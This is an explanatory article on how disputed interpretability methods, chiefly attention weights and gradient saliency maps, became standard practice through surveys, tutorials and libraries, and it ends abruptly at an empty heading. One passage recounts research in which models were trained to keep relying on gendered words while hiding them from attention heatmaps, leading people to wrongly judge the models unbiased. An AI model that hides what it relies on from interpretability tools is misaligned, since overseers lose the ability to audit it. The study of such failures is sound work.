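# How tutorials, surveys and software turned contested interpretability methods into standard practice

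## What interpretability methods claim, and how they are taught

Interpretability methods produce a human-readable account of what a trained machine learning model does, or why it does it. People want such accounts because a modern model consists of numbers, often billions of them, and nobody can tell by reading them why a bank's model refused a loan or a chatbot gave a particular answer.

Six of these methods became standard practice while researchers were still arguing over what the outputs show. A method is standard practice once people use it in work on another subject without arguing that it is valid there. For example, a medical paper might print a heatmap beside each scan without justifying the method.

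### What a neural network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in an image, or the fields of a loan application. The numbers pass through a series of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The results, called activations, are the input to the next layer. The last layer produces an output score for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is the prediction. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the predictions on example data are good. Engineers don't pick the weights by hand, so they don't know in advance what any one weight is for.

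Suppose a toy network has two inputs, *a* and *b*. One unit computes *a* − *b*, another computes *b* − *a*, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The output score is three times the first activation plus twice the second. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the activations are 1 and 0, and the score is 3.

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes when each input changes by a tiny amount. Here, raising *a* by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03 and raising *b* by 0.01 lowers it by 0.03, so the gradient is (3, −3). If *b* is 3 instead, the activations become 0 and 1, the score is 2, and the gradient is (−2, 2), so raising *b* now raises the score. A gradient describes the network at one input and may be wrong about a nearby one. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) warned that moving a single pixel may likewise produce a very different heatmap when the heatmap is computed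 from gradients.

Before a language model can process text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The model then outputs a score for every token that could come next. To write a paragraph, the system uses these scores to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

### One prediction or the whole model

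Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, call an explanation local if it covers a single decision, such as why the model refused a particular applicant, and global if it covers the model's overall behavior, such as how income affects its decisions across all applicants. The six methods differ in which kind they provide, and people sometimes use a local method as if it were global.

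| Method | What the user sees | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Numbers between 0 and 1 by which the model weights each input position when it combines information from several | One prediction |
| Saliency map | A heatmap over the pixels of an image | One prediction |
| LIME and SHAP | A score for each part of the input | One prediction, though users also average SHAP scores over many |
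| Probing classifier (probe) | The accuracy of a small classifier that predicts some property, such as a word's part of speech, from activations | Activations across a data set |
| Sparse autoencoder | A few active features, out of many, into which a second network rewrites the model's activations | Activations, on one input or across a data set |
| Chain of thought | The reasoning text a language model writes before its final answer | One answer |

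Feature attributions, such as saliency maps and the scores from LIME and SHAP, give each part of an input a score meant to show how much that part mattered to one prediction. A heatmap of these scores is a claim about the model, and it can be false even though it looks like a measurement.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) asked researchers to distinguish plausible explanations, which look convincing to a person, from faithful ones, which reflect the computation the model performed.

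They invented a case in which explanations are useful but not faithful. A program labels texts and highlights the words that supposedly drove each label. When the label is right, it highlights random content words. When the label is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users find the content words more convincing, so they rely on the program when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, and their own decisions improve. The highlights are useful, and plausible when the label is right, but they are unrelated to how the program chose the label. The case is fictional because such a program would have to detect its own errors. But it shows that a study in which explanations help people do a task better does not establish that the explanations are faithful.

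Faithfulness is hard to test directly. A researcher can grade a prediction by comparing it with the right answer, but to grade an explanation she would need the true explanation, and, as Molnar and colleagues point out, nobody knows what that looks like. Human judges cannot supply it either, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one.

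The term "ground truth" adds to the confusion between plausibility and faithfulness. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) surveys a data set whose annotators highlighted the words that justified their own labels, and calls those highlights "ground-truth explanations". The survey correctly classifies comparing a model's explanations with these highlights as a test of plausibility, but a reader who sees only the phrase "ground truth" could easily take a high score as evidence of faithfulness. If a model reached the right label by a shortcut, an explanation that accurately identified the shortcut would score badly on this test.

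That leaves indirect tests, and each one rests on an assumption. One common family deletes parts of the input. Let *s*(*x*) be the probability that the model assigns to its prediction on the full text *x*, and let *R* be the words an explanation picks out. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures in 2019:

- sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(only the words in *R*), where lower is better
- comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without the words in *R*), where higher is better

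Suppose a model is 95% confident that the review "dreadful and boring" is negative, and would be just as confident with either adjective alone. An explanation picks out "dreadful". Keeping only that word leaves the confidence unchanged, so sufficiency is 0, which is excellent. Deleting it also leaves the confidence unchanged, because "boring" is still there, so comprehensiveness is 0, which is poor. Whether the explanation is faithful depends on whether "this word mattered" means that the word was enough or that it was needed. Deletion also leaves broken text unlike anything in the training data, and the model may be reacting to that.

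How to measure faithfulness is still unsettled. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (November 2026) compared these two measures with a third, infidelity, which is the average squared gap between the change in score that an attribution predicts and the change that perturbing the input produces. They proved that any two of the three can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that this happens because "accurately represents the model" leaves choices open, not because of sloppy measurement, and that an auditor has to justify those choices by what the explanation is for. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, also treats faithfulness as an open problem, since conclusions vary with the task and the model.

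An explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore thought the steady run of papers proving methods unfaithful by counterexample was unproductive. They proposed asking instead how faithful a method is for a particular model and kind of input. Their proposal bears on every critique of the six methods. It is fair to the methods, but users would have to show that a method is faithful enough for their own task, a step they skip in standard practice.

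### A word without an agreed meaning

Lipton had found a more basic problem four years earlier. Researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on the meaning and nobody had written it down, or the term was ill-defined and claims that used it had a "quasi-scientific character". His reading of the literature suggested the second.

Lipton's evidence was that authors wanted different things from interpretability. Some wanted grounds for trusting a model, some wanted hints about causes, and others wanted a check on fairness. He argued that accuracy on test data captures none of these aims. He cited a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as *less* likely to die. The prediction matched the data, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would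 have withdrawn the care that lowered their risk.

The properties that authors called interpretability varied just as much. Some meant transparency, which could mean that a person can step through the whole calculation, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure is well understood. Others meant explanations produced after the fact, which may tell a user something useful without showing how the model works. Linear models are often said to be more interpretable than neural networks, which is true on some of these meanings and false on others. For example, a linear model with thousands of hand-built inputs is harder to step through than a small network. Lipton asked authors to choose a definition and then show that their method met it. He also warned that tuning explanations to satisfy people may produce, deliberately or not, explanations that are plausible but misleading.

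Ten years later, few papers do what he asked and define what their explanations should achieve. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% contained a formal definition of an explainability objective, while 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. The figures are rough, since the team checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, but the gap between the 11% that defined an objective and the 56% that claimed to evaluate faithfulness is too wide for that to matter much.

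### How a method reaches its users

Many people who use an interpretability method have never read the paper that introduced it, let alone the papers that criticized it. They learn the method from a survey article, a conference tutorial, a textbook, lecture slides or a software library that lets them run it without implementing it. Whether they also learn the known limits on what its output shows depends on what the teacher or developer had room to include.

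McMahan and McFarland (2021), in *Creative Destruction*, used a corpus of millions of journal articles to trace what happened to papers after a review cited them. On average, their later citations fell sharply because other authors cited the review instead, and attention moved to a handful of papers that linked separate clusters of work. McMahan and McFarland argue that reviews make a field coherent partly by suppressing its internal conflicts. Machine learning surveys may behave differently, since the study used citation counts from many disciplines and counted as reviews only articles in the *Annual Reviews* journals, whose editors invite established experts. Still, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, similarly complained that recent reviews in their own field had organized the methods but largely failed to confront the critiques.

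The 2020 survey by Molnar and colleagues mentions doubts about saliency maps where a student could easily miss them. The survey judged that the field had reached "a first state of readiness", listed software for it, and gave several pages to open problems such as correlated inputs and missing error bars. The main critique of saliency maps is a 2018 paper on sanity checks, which test whether a method's output changes when someone destroys the thing it is supposed to explain. The survey cites that paper only by reference number, in a sentence about known weaknesses. The paragraph that describes saliency maps explains how to read the heatmap but contains no warning, so a student who looked up the method there would not learn that anyone doubted it.

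Textbook authors have more space and more authority. Ludwik Fleck, a microbiologist who wrote on the sociology of science in the 1930s, thought that claims come to be stated with more certainty as they spread. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwik Fleck*, researchers writing for one another hedge with phrases like "it seems that", and textbook authors then fit the provisional claims into a system that newcomers learn as fact. Fleck drew on the history of medicine, mainly that of syphilis, and did not quantify the pattern, so it is a hypothesis to check against particular books. An online textbook can also become more cautious if its author adds a section on limitations years later, and a reader who assumes the section was in the first edition will get the order of events wrong.

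A conference tutorial is a session of a few hours in which researchers teach a topic to their peers. That is enough time to discuss a dispute about a method, and the presenters may have taken part in it. The slides contain less than the talk. A lecturer can spend ten minutes explaining why a heatmap misleads while the slide shows only the heatmap, so a missing caveat in a slide deck is weak evidence that the audience never heard one.

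Software libraries leave out the most caveats. An example notebook has to run and end in a picture, but it gives no error when the explanation is unfaithful to the model. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave eleven data scientists a model, a data set with common flaws planted in it, and a public tool, either the SHAP package or a package for models simple enough to plot directly. Each participant also got a printed tutorial based on the tools' own documentation and examples. On average they noticed 2.5 of the six flaws, yet rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. Although the tutorial explained the values in the plots, most participants were confused by them and carried on anyway. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". In a follow-up survey of 197 people, few could accurately describe what the plots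 showed.

People misread both tools, even the one whose plots display the model itself, so doubtful faithfulness cannot be the only problem. People had a written explanation and still misread the tools, which suggests that adding to the documentation would not be enough to prevent misuse. Kaur (2024) later pointed to several studies in which practitioners and lay users over-trusted such tools. In a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, more practitioners cited ease of implementation or documentation than rigorous research backing as a reason for choosing a method.

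### Three dates

For each of the six methods, then, three dates need comparing.

The first is when the method became easy to use. For LIME and SHAP, that means the release of a library. Attention weights and chain of thought hardly need a library, since the model already computes the weights and anyone can read the chain of thought.

The second is when the main critique first appeared publicly. Conference publication often comes months later, and in a fast-moving field, using that later date can put events in the wrong order.

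The third is when teaching material first included the critique. A citation alone is much weaker than a paragraph that explains what goes wrong in the place where the method is taught, and the two may appear years apart.

The order of events affects where the fault lies. Teachers could not have taught a critique that nobody had yet written. If they taught it promptly and careless use still grew, missing caveats were not the main problem. Even if a library came first, then a tutorial that omitted the critique, then wide use, that order would not prove that the tutorial caused the use. Proving that would require evidence of where users learned the method and why they chose it.

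## Attention weights as explanations

The attention mechanism was developed to improve machine translation. Earlier translation networks compressed the whole source sentence into one vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and wrote the translation from that vector alone, which worked badly for long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced a network that kept a separate vector for every source word. Before producing each word of the translation, the network blended those vectors in new proportions, called attention weights.

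### From scores to weights

Most current models use a version of attention from *Attention Is All You Need* by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. For every token, the model computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it compares that token's query *q* with the key *k* of each position, then uses the results to blend the values *v*:

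- score of position *j* = (*q* · *k*ⱼ) / √*d*
- weight *α*ⱼ = exp(score of *j*) / (sum of exp(score) over all positions)
- output = *α*₁*v*₁ + *α*₂*v*₂ + … + *α*ₙ*v*ₙ

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. A key has *d* entries, and dividing by the square root of *d* stops the scores from growing so large that training stalls. The formula for the weights is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2.2 and 0 become weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

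Suppose two tokens have values that are single numbers, 1.00 and 1.02. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the output is 0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 1.02 = 1.002. With the weights swapped, it is 1.018. A heatmap would highlight the first token in one case and the second in the other, yet the rest of the network would receive almost the same number. If the values were 1 and 5, the same swap would move the output from 1.4 to 4.6. A heatmap shows only the weights, so readers can't tell from it whether the swap would change the output a little or a lot.

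### From alignment charts to explanations

Bahdanau and colleagues drew the weights as a grid, with English words along one side, French words along the other, and brighter squares for larger weights. Most of the bright squares lay on the diagonal, but they ran the other way for "European Economic Area", which French puts in reverse order. They wrote that the grid shows which source positions "were considered more important" for each translated word. But they also explained that each source word's vector carried information about the whole sentence, with a focus on nearby words. A large weight on a word's vector is therefore partly a weight on its neighbors.

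Attention moved from text to pictures within months. Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, built a network that writes captions for photographs. It divides the photograph into a 14 by 14 grid and, for each word of the caption, computes one weight for each of the 196 cells. To display the weights, the team enlarged the grid sixteenfold, blurred it and laid it over the photograph. They wrote that this added "an extra layer of interpretability", and used the pictures to get an intuition for why the network had made particular mistakes. The highlighted areas are less precise than they look, because the blurring produces some of their smoothness and neighboring grid cells draw on heavily overlapping parts of the image.

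Medical researchers were early users of attention weights as explanations. In 2016 Choi and colleagues introduced RETAIN, an attention model for health records, and described it as interpretable in the paper's title. In 2018 Mullenbach and colleagues used attention to explain why a model assigned particular diagnosis codes to a hospital note. If a note described a fall at home and bleeding around the brain, for instance, the model would assign one code for home accidents and another for the hemorrhage, and the weights would highlight a passage for each. The team asked people to judge the highlighted passages, which tested whether the explanations were plausible.

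Vaswani and colleagues, too, suggested that attention might make models more interpretable, as a "side benefit". Transformers produce too many attention weights to print in a paper, so people built tools to view them. The best known, BertViz, was described by Jesse Vig in 2019. It draws lines between tokens, with stronger lines for larger weights, and lets the user click through the model's layers. By then attention heatmaps were several years old, but the first direct tests of them as explanations were just appearing.

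### The critiques of 2019

When Jain and Wallace (2019) posted *Attention is not Explanation* that February, they knew of no earlier formal evaluation of whether attention explains a model's predictions. They acknowledged in a footnote that one of them had himself presented attention as interpretable. Most of their experiments used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word. An attention layer combines the vectors, and a final layer uses the result to make a prediction. They trained such models to judge movie reviews, sort news stories, find drug side effects in tweets, recognize diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries, answer questions, and decide whether one sentence follows from another.

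Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explained predictions faithfully, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared the weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which record how far the prediction moves when someone deletes a word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order all the words identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Across the data sets, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out scores. On all but one data set, leave-one-out scores agreed better with gradients than with attention weights.

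When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word on its own, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. This suggests that the problem is the BiLSTM's mixing of information between words before attention is applied, since the heatmap still assigns each weight to a single word. Mohankumar and colleagues observed in 2020 that mixing also makes the vectors similar to one another, so real networks can come close to the case of 1.00 and 1.02.

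Jain and Wallace also expected different weights to produce different predictions. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times without changing anything else in the network, and often the prediction barely changed. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value, or 0.05 for question answering. In one scathing movie review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model's score was 0.01, firmly negative, with either set. For many texts, the search found weights that hardly overlapped with the originals.

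Diabetes was an exception. For patients the model classified as diabetic, moving the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the summary were nearly decisive. Jain and Wallace also listed weaknesses of their tests: gradients are not a ground truth for which words matter to a model, unimportant words add noise to τ, and a trained attention layer might never produce the weights their search found.

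By April 2019, *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* had applied the same tests to hospital notes. The critique therefore took about two months to reach one of the fields that had adopted attention as an explanation.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently applied a less demanding test. They examined only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, not whether each vector still represented its word. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the model changed its decision about a text's topic or a reviewer's rating.

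Removing the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in models that assigned weights to whole sentences, neither removal changed the decision for 84% to 90% of the documents, depending on the data set, even though a typical document had ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith then removed weights from the top of a ranking down until the decision changed, which should take few removals if the ranking is good. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words, ranking by gradients took fewer removals than ranking by attention for more than half of the documents. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

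The gradient ranking had an advantage because it measures how the decision responds to each weight, which is close to what the test measures. Even so, people who read a heatmap assume that the weights themselves indicate importance. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention predicts importance "noisily", which is a milder claim than Jain and Wallace's title, "Attention is not Explanation", and probably a more accurate one.

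### The reply and its four tests

Sarah Wiegreffe, who had worked on the 2018 model for diagnosis codes, answered Jain and Wallace with Yuval Pinter, first in a blog post and then in a paper that August, *Attention is not not Explanation*. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, and no trained model had produced the results. An average movie review in the data has 179 tokens, and the output is a single number, so many combinations of weights will produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that people offer attention as "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", so the existence of another one proves little.

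In "Attention is not not Explanation" (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on yes-or-no classification of single texts. In one, they set all the attention weights equal and retrained the model. On the two news data sets, this lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Those models didn't need attention, so its weights could hardly explain their predictions. Some of Jain and Wallace's evidence therefore came from tasks unsuited to testing whether attention explains predictions.

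Wiegreffe and Pinter also measured how much attention weights vary by chance, by training eight models that differed only in their random starting point. The weights stayed similar for short movie-review sentences but varied a great deal for records of patients without diabetes. This made the divergent weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those patients less impressive.

They also moved the weights into a simpler model that sees each word in isolation, to find out whether the weights picked out useful words. And they trained a complete adversary, a second model that had to match the first one's predictions while pushing its weights as far from the first one's as possible. They then gave the simpler model the adversary's weights too. The F1 scores were:

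| Data set | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, BiLSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Movie-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full movie reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

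The learned weights clearly carry information, and on three of the four data sets the adversary's weights are much worse. But the test shows only that the learned weights point to informative words, not that the BiLSTM relied on those words. A hand-made list of words like "brilliant" and "dreadful" might also help the simple model.

On full movie reviews, the adversary's predictions differed from the original model's by only 0.014 on average, even though its attention weights diverged from the original's by more than half the maximum possible amount. That divergence was smaller than the one Jain and Wallace had found by altering weights text by text, but Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed with the critics that the result should worry anyone who wants attention to provide one true, faithful explanation.

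Later work by Pruthi and colleagues largely answers the defense that the adversary is a different model, so both heatmaps might be faithful, each to its own model. As Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) recount in *Is Attention Explanation?*, Pruthi's team trained models on data in which gendered words such as pronouns helped to predict the answer, and penalized the models for giving those words attention. The models went on using the words, but the words disappeared from the heatmaps, and people who looked at the heatmaps wrongly concluded that the models were unbiased. A low weight is therefore no proof that a model ignored a word, although this result doesn't show that ordinary training hides words in the same way.

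### What the two sides agreed on

The exchange was friendlier than its titles suggest. Jain and Wallace revised their paper after the blog post, and the two groups later worked together on a model that uses attention to select an excerpt and then classifies the text from the excerpt alone. The classifier therefore cannot have used words outside the excerpt, but the excerpt doesn't show how the classifier used it or why the model selected it.

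In a joint talk in December 2023, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, the two first authors, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023), said that both groups had wanted faithful explanations of single predictions and had found alternative weights, and that whether attention is explanation depends on the data set and the model. In their view, attention in recurrent networks can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, and researchers have to evaluate faithfulness and plausibility separately. They also acknowledged a second reading of the 2019 results, in which attention is a less credible faithful explanation if the weights vary widely between random starting points while predictions hardly change.

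Jain accepted that a prediction can have several valid causes, but still asked whether attention shows which of them the model used. None of the four tests answers this question for individual predictions, though most heatmaps are presented as explanations of individual predictions.

### What readers of surveys learned

By 2022 the dispute had produced dozens of papers, but Bibal and colleagues found no in-depth introduction to it. Surveys mentioned the debate only briefly, and some added nothing to it. Papers from different areas often didn't cite one another, and some papers within the same area didn't either. Most teams picked their own model and tested it on one or two tasks of their choice, so their results were hard to compare.

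Vashishth and colleagues found in 2019 that attention does little in models that classify a single text, but that altering the weights clearly hurts performance in tasks with two texts, such as translation. This result should be better known because, if it is right, much of the dispute was about the tasks where attention matters least. However, Jain and Wallace had found weak correlations on two-text tasks as well, which complicates this account.

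Even surveys that covered the dispute could mislead. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (de Santana Correia and Colombini, 2021) reported that Jain and Wallace had found weights similar to the original ones that gave a different result, when they had found different weights that gave a similar result. The same passage summarized Vashishth's work as showing that attention weights are interpretable, but omitted that this depends on the task. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) described both 2019 papers correctly and urged extreme care, but just before that it called the weights "a direct indication" of what is most important to the model, which is the claim in dispute.

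Later work has somewhat weakened the evidence from the one experiment that both sides accepted in 2019. In *Order in the Court*, Neely and colleagues (2021) compared attention with LIME, SHAP variants and several other methods. According to Bibal and colleagues, Neely's team found little agreement among any of them and concluded that researchers should stop using agreement between methods as a test. A low correlation with gradients is weak evidence against attention if the established methods don't agree with each other either.

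### The advice to use saliency instead

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) thought that the debate had skipped the obvious question of why people used attention weights instead of saliency methods. Most people who print attention weights want to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and researchers designed saliency methods to show this. These methods typically follow the computation from the input words to the output, whereas attention weights describe one step in the middle, after information from different words may already have mixed. They added that convenience did not justify using attention, because computing a gradient takes one line of code. They also found it odd that critics evaluated attention by comparing it with gradients, since a user who trusts the gradients could use those instead.

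Bastings and Filippova made a strong argument against attention, but the saliency methods they recommended instead were also disputed. Researchers had challenged these methods at least two years earlier, most prominently in the 2018 paper on sanity checks, which Bastings and Filippova did not cite. They declined to endorse any particular method and warned that some had proved unreliable, citing a 2017 critique. But the warning comes near the end, after the advice, so a hurried reader could easily replace attention with another disputed method.

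Bibal and colleagues gave two reasons for continuing to work on attention. Models learn it anyway, so it would be useful if it could also serve as an explanation, and the dispute had prompted attempts to repair it. Some teams changed the training so that each word's vector stays distinct from its neighbors', and reported more faithful weights. Others trained attention to match the words that people highlight, which makes the heatmaps more plausible but doesn't guarantee that they are faithful. The intuitive repair of forcing the model to concentrate its attention on a few words may backfire. Meister and colleagues found in 2021 that it generally weakened the link between attention and other measures of importance.

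### Many heads and many layers

Most of the 2019 experiments used models with a single attention layer that produced one weight per word. A transformer has many layers, and each layer contains several heads, which are copies of the attention mechanism with their own queries, keys and values. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer. Jain and Wiegreffe calculated that a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters produces about 160,000 attention patterns when it reads 100 tokens (40 layers times 40 heads times 100 tokens).

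Nobody can inspect all of a transformer's attention weights, so users choose a few or combine them. With BERT, an early transformer that many people used for classification, users often take the last layer's weights from a special token that stands for the whole text and combine them across heads. But by the last layer, every vector has repeatedly absorbed information from other tokens, so the mixing problem that Jain and Wallace suspected in a BiLSTM is likely to be worse.

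A token's contribution to the output depends on its value as well as its attention weight, as Kobayashi and colleagues stressed in 2020. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the output, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 adds 0.5. A heatmap of the weights would show the first token as nine times as important, though it contributes less than a fifth as much.

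Attention has proved more useful for studying what a head does across many texts. Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT that link verbs to their objects, or nouns to words like "the". Other researchers removed heads to see which mattered, and found that many weren't needed. This work treats the weights as clues to a mechanism but doesn't explain why a model gave a particular answer. By 2023 Jain and Wiegreffe themselves considered attention "no longer very useful" for explaining single predictions, though still important for understanding how transformers work.

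### Attention heatmaps in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers that discuss attention as an explanation are mostly by people who know about the dispute, so they can't show how many others print heatmaps without comment. They do show that attention still has users and defenders. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case and offers the sentences with the highest attention weights as an explanation. It summarizes the critique, agrees with Wiegreffe and Pinter, and deletes the top sentences to see whether the predictions change. This test is better than standard practice because it provides evidence for the task at hand. The strength of that evidence depends on what the deletions are compared with, since deleting any sentence might change a prediction. Serrano and Smith compared attention with random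 and gradient rankings for this reason.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies language models that use a word after being told not to. One hypothesis was that attention to the instruction would differ between failures and successes, but it barely did. Averaged over heads and layers, the forbidden word received a weight of 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and the words "Do not" received 0.006 in both. The paper warns that attention weights are "a *routing* signal" and don't directly indicate what information a model uses. The warning applies to the negative result too, since the models may have processed the instruction differently in ways the weights don't show. Averaging could also hide a single head that made the difference.

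General introductions now include the caveat, though sometimes awkwardly. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) says that the weights "provide some interpretability" by showing which inputs influence each output, then cautions against over-interpreting them a few sentences later. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) gives users clearer guidance. It treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses that researchers have to check by intervening on the model, for example by disabling a head and measuring what changes.

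## Saliency maps for image classifiers

The saliency methods that Bastings and Filippova recommended in place of attention come from research on photographs, most of it on convolutional networks. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across a picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern appears. Later layers apply filters to these feature maps, so the first layers detect edges and later ones detect larger patterns such as eyes or wheels. The final layers turn the last feature maps into a score for each class, such as "dog".

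### The plain gradient

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced one of the first saliency maps for convolutional networks.

1. Run the network on *x* and record *S*.
2. Compute the gradient ∂*S*/∂*x* for every pixel.
3. Ignore the signs, keep the largest of each pixel's red, green and blue values, and draw the result as a heatmap.

Near the image, *S* is approximately *w* · *x* + *b*, where *w* is this gradient. The map therefore shows the weights of a linear approximation of the network near that image. Slightly changing the color of a bright pixel would change the score. People tend to assume that bright pixels caused the prediction, which can be wrong.

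In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) showed how it goes wrong with a network that has a single input: *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*). ReLU is the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) works the example at *x* = 2:

- at *x* = 0, *f* = 1 − ReLU(1) = 0
- at *x* = 2, *f* = 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1
- for every *x* above 1, *f* is flat, so the gradient at *x* = 2 is 0

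Moving *x* from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1, yet the gradient at *x* = 2 is zero, so it attributes none of that increase to *x*. This is called saturation. Similarly, if an image has more than enough stripes for a classifier to recognize a zebra, slightly more stripe may not change the output, and the stripes would then be dark on the map.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a repair. The user picks a baseline image *x̄*, usually all black, and the software computes for each pixel *i*:

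- attribution = (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x̄* + *α*(*x* − *x̄*))/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

The software fades the picture in from black, computes the gradient at many points along the way, and multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the total change in that pixel's value. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 while *x* goes from 0 to 1 and 0 while it goes from 1 to 2. The average slope is 0.5 and the change in *x* is 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the whole rise in the output. With many pixels, the attributions add up to the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's score.

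With a black baseline, the repair gives black pixels no attribution even if the network relied on them, because *x*ᵢ − *x̄*ᵢ is zero for every black pixel. This is a problem for X-rays, where a dark area can be the finding. Users can choose another baseline, but that changes the explanation, and the formula doesn't determine which baseline is right.

### Guided backpropagation

Software computes a gradient backward, from the score through each layer to the pixels. At each ReLU, the plain gradient passes through if the unit was active and becomes zero if it was not. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), also replaces negative values with zero on the way back. If *R* is the value arriving at a unit from the layer above:

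- plain gradient: pass *R* on if the unit's activation is positive, otherwise 0
- guided backpropagation: pass *R* on if the activation and *R* are both positive, otherwise 0

Suppose three units have activations of 2, 3 and 0, and receive values of 0.4, −0.5 and 1.1 in the backward pass. The plain gradient method passes back 0.4, −0.5 and 0. Guided backpropagation passes back 0.4, 0 and 0, so it also discards the negative value, which is evidence against the class.

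The result is no longer the gradient of the score, and it still suffers from saturation. Its advantage was the appearance of its maps. *Striving for Simplicity* reported "cleaner visualizations" than an older method, and the maps do look much sharper than the speckled ones from plain gradients.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues posted *Grad-CAM* (2016) in October of that year. Their method stops at the last convolutional layer instead of going all the way back to the pixels. Call that layer's feature maps *A*¹, *A*², and so on:

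- weight of map *k*: *α*ₖ = the average of ∂*S*/∂*A*ᵏ over all positions in the map
- heatmap = ReLU(*α*₁*A*¹ + *α*₂*A*² + …)

For example, a classifier might produce two feature maps of four cells each. The first has a 4 in the top left cell and zeros elsewhere, with a weight of 0.5. The second has a 2 in the bottom right cell and zeros elsewhere, with a weight of −0.3. The weighted sum is 2 in the top left and −0.6 in the bottom right, and ReLU sets the negative value to zero. The software enlarges the resulting heatmap, which has one bright cell, and lays it over the photograph.

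Grad-CAM heatmaps are coarse because the network's last feature maps have far fewer cells than the image has pixels. For finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the enlarged heatmap, pixel by pixel, by a guided backpropagation map and called the result Guided Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM works on an existing convolutional network without retraining it. According to *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, a paper on chest X-rays, Grad-CAM and its predecessor became widely used because they are simple and practical.

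### Two randomization tests

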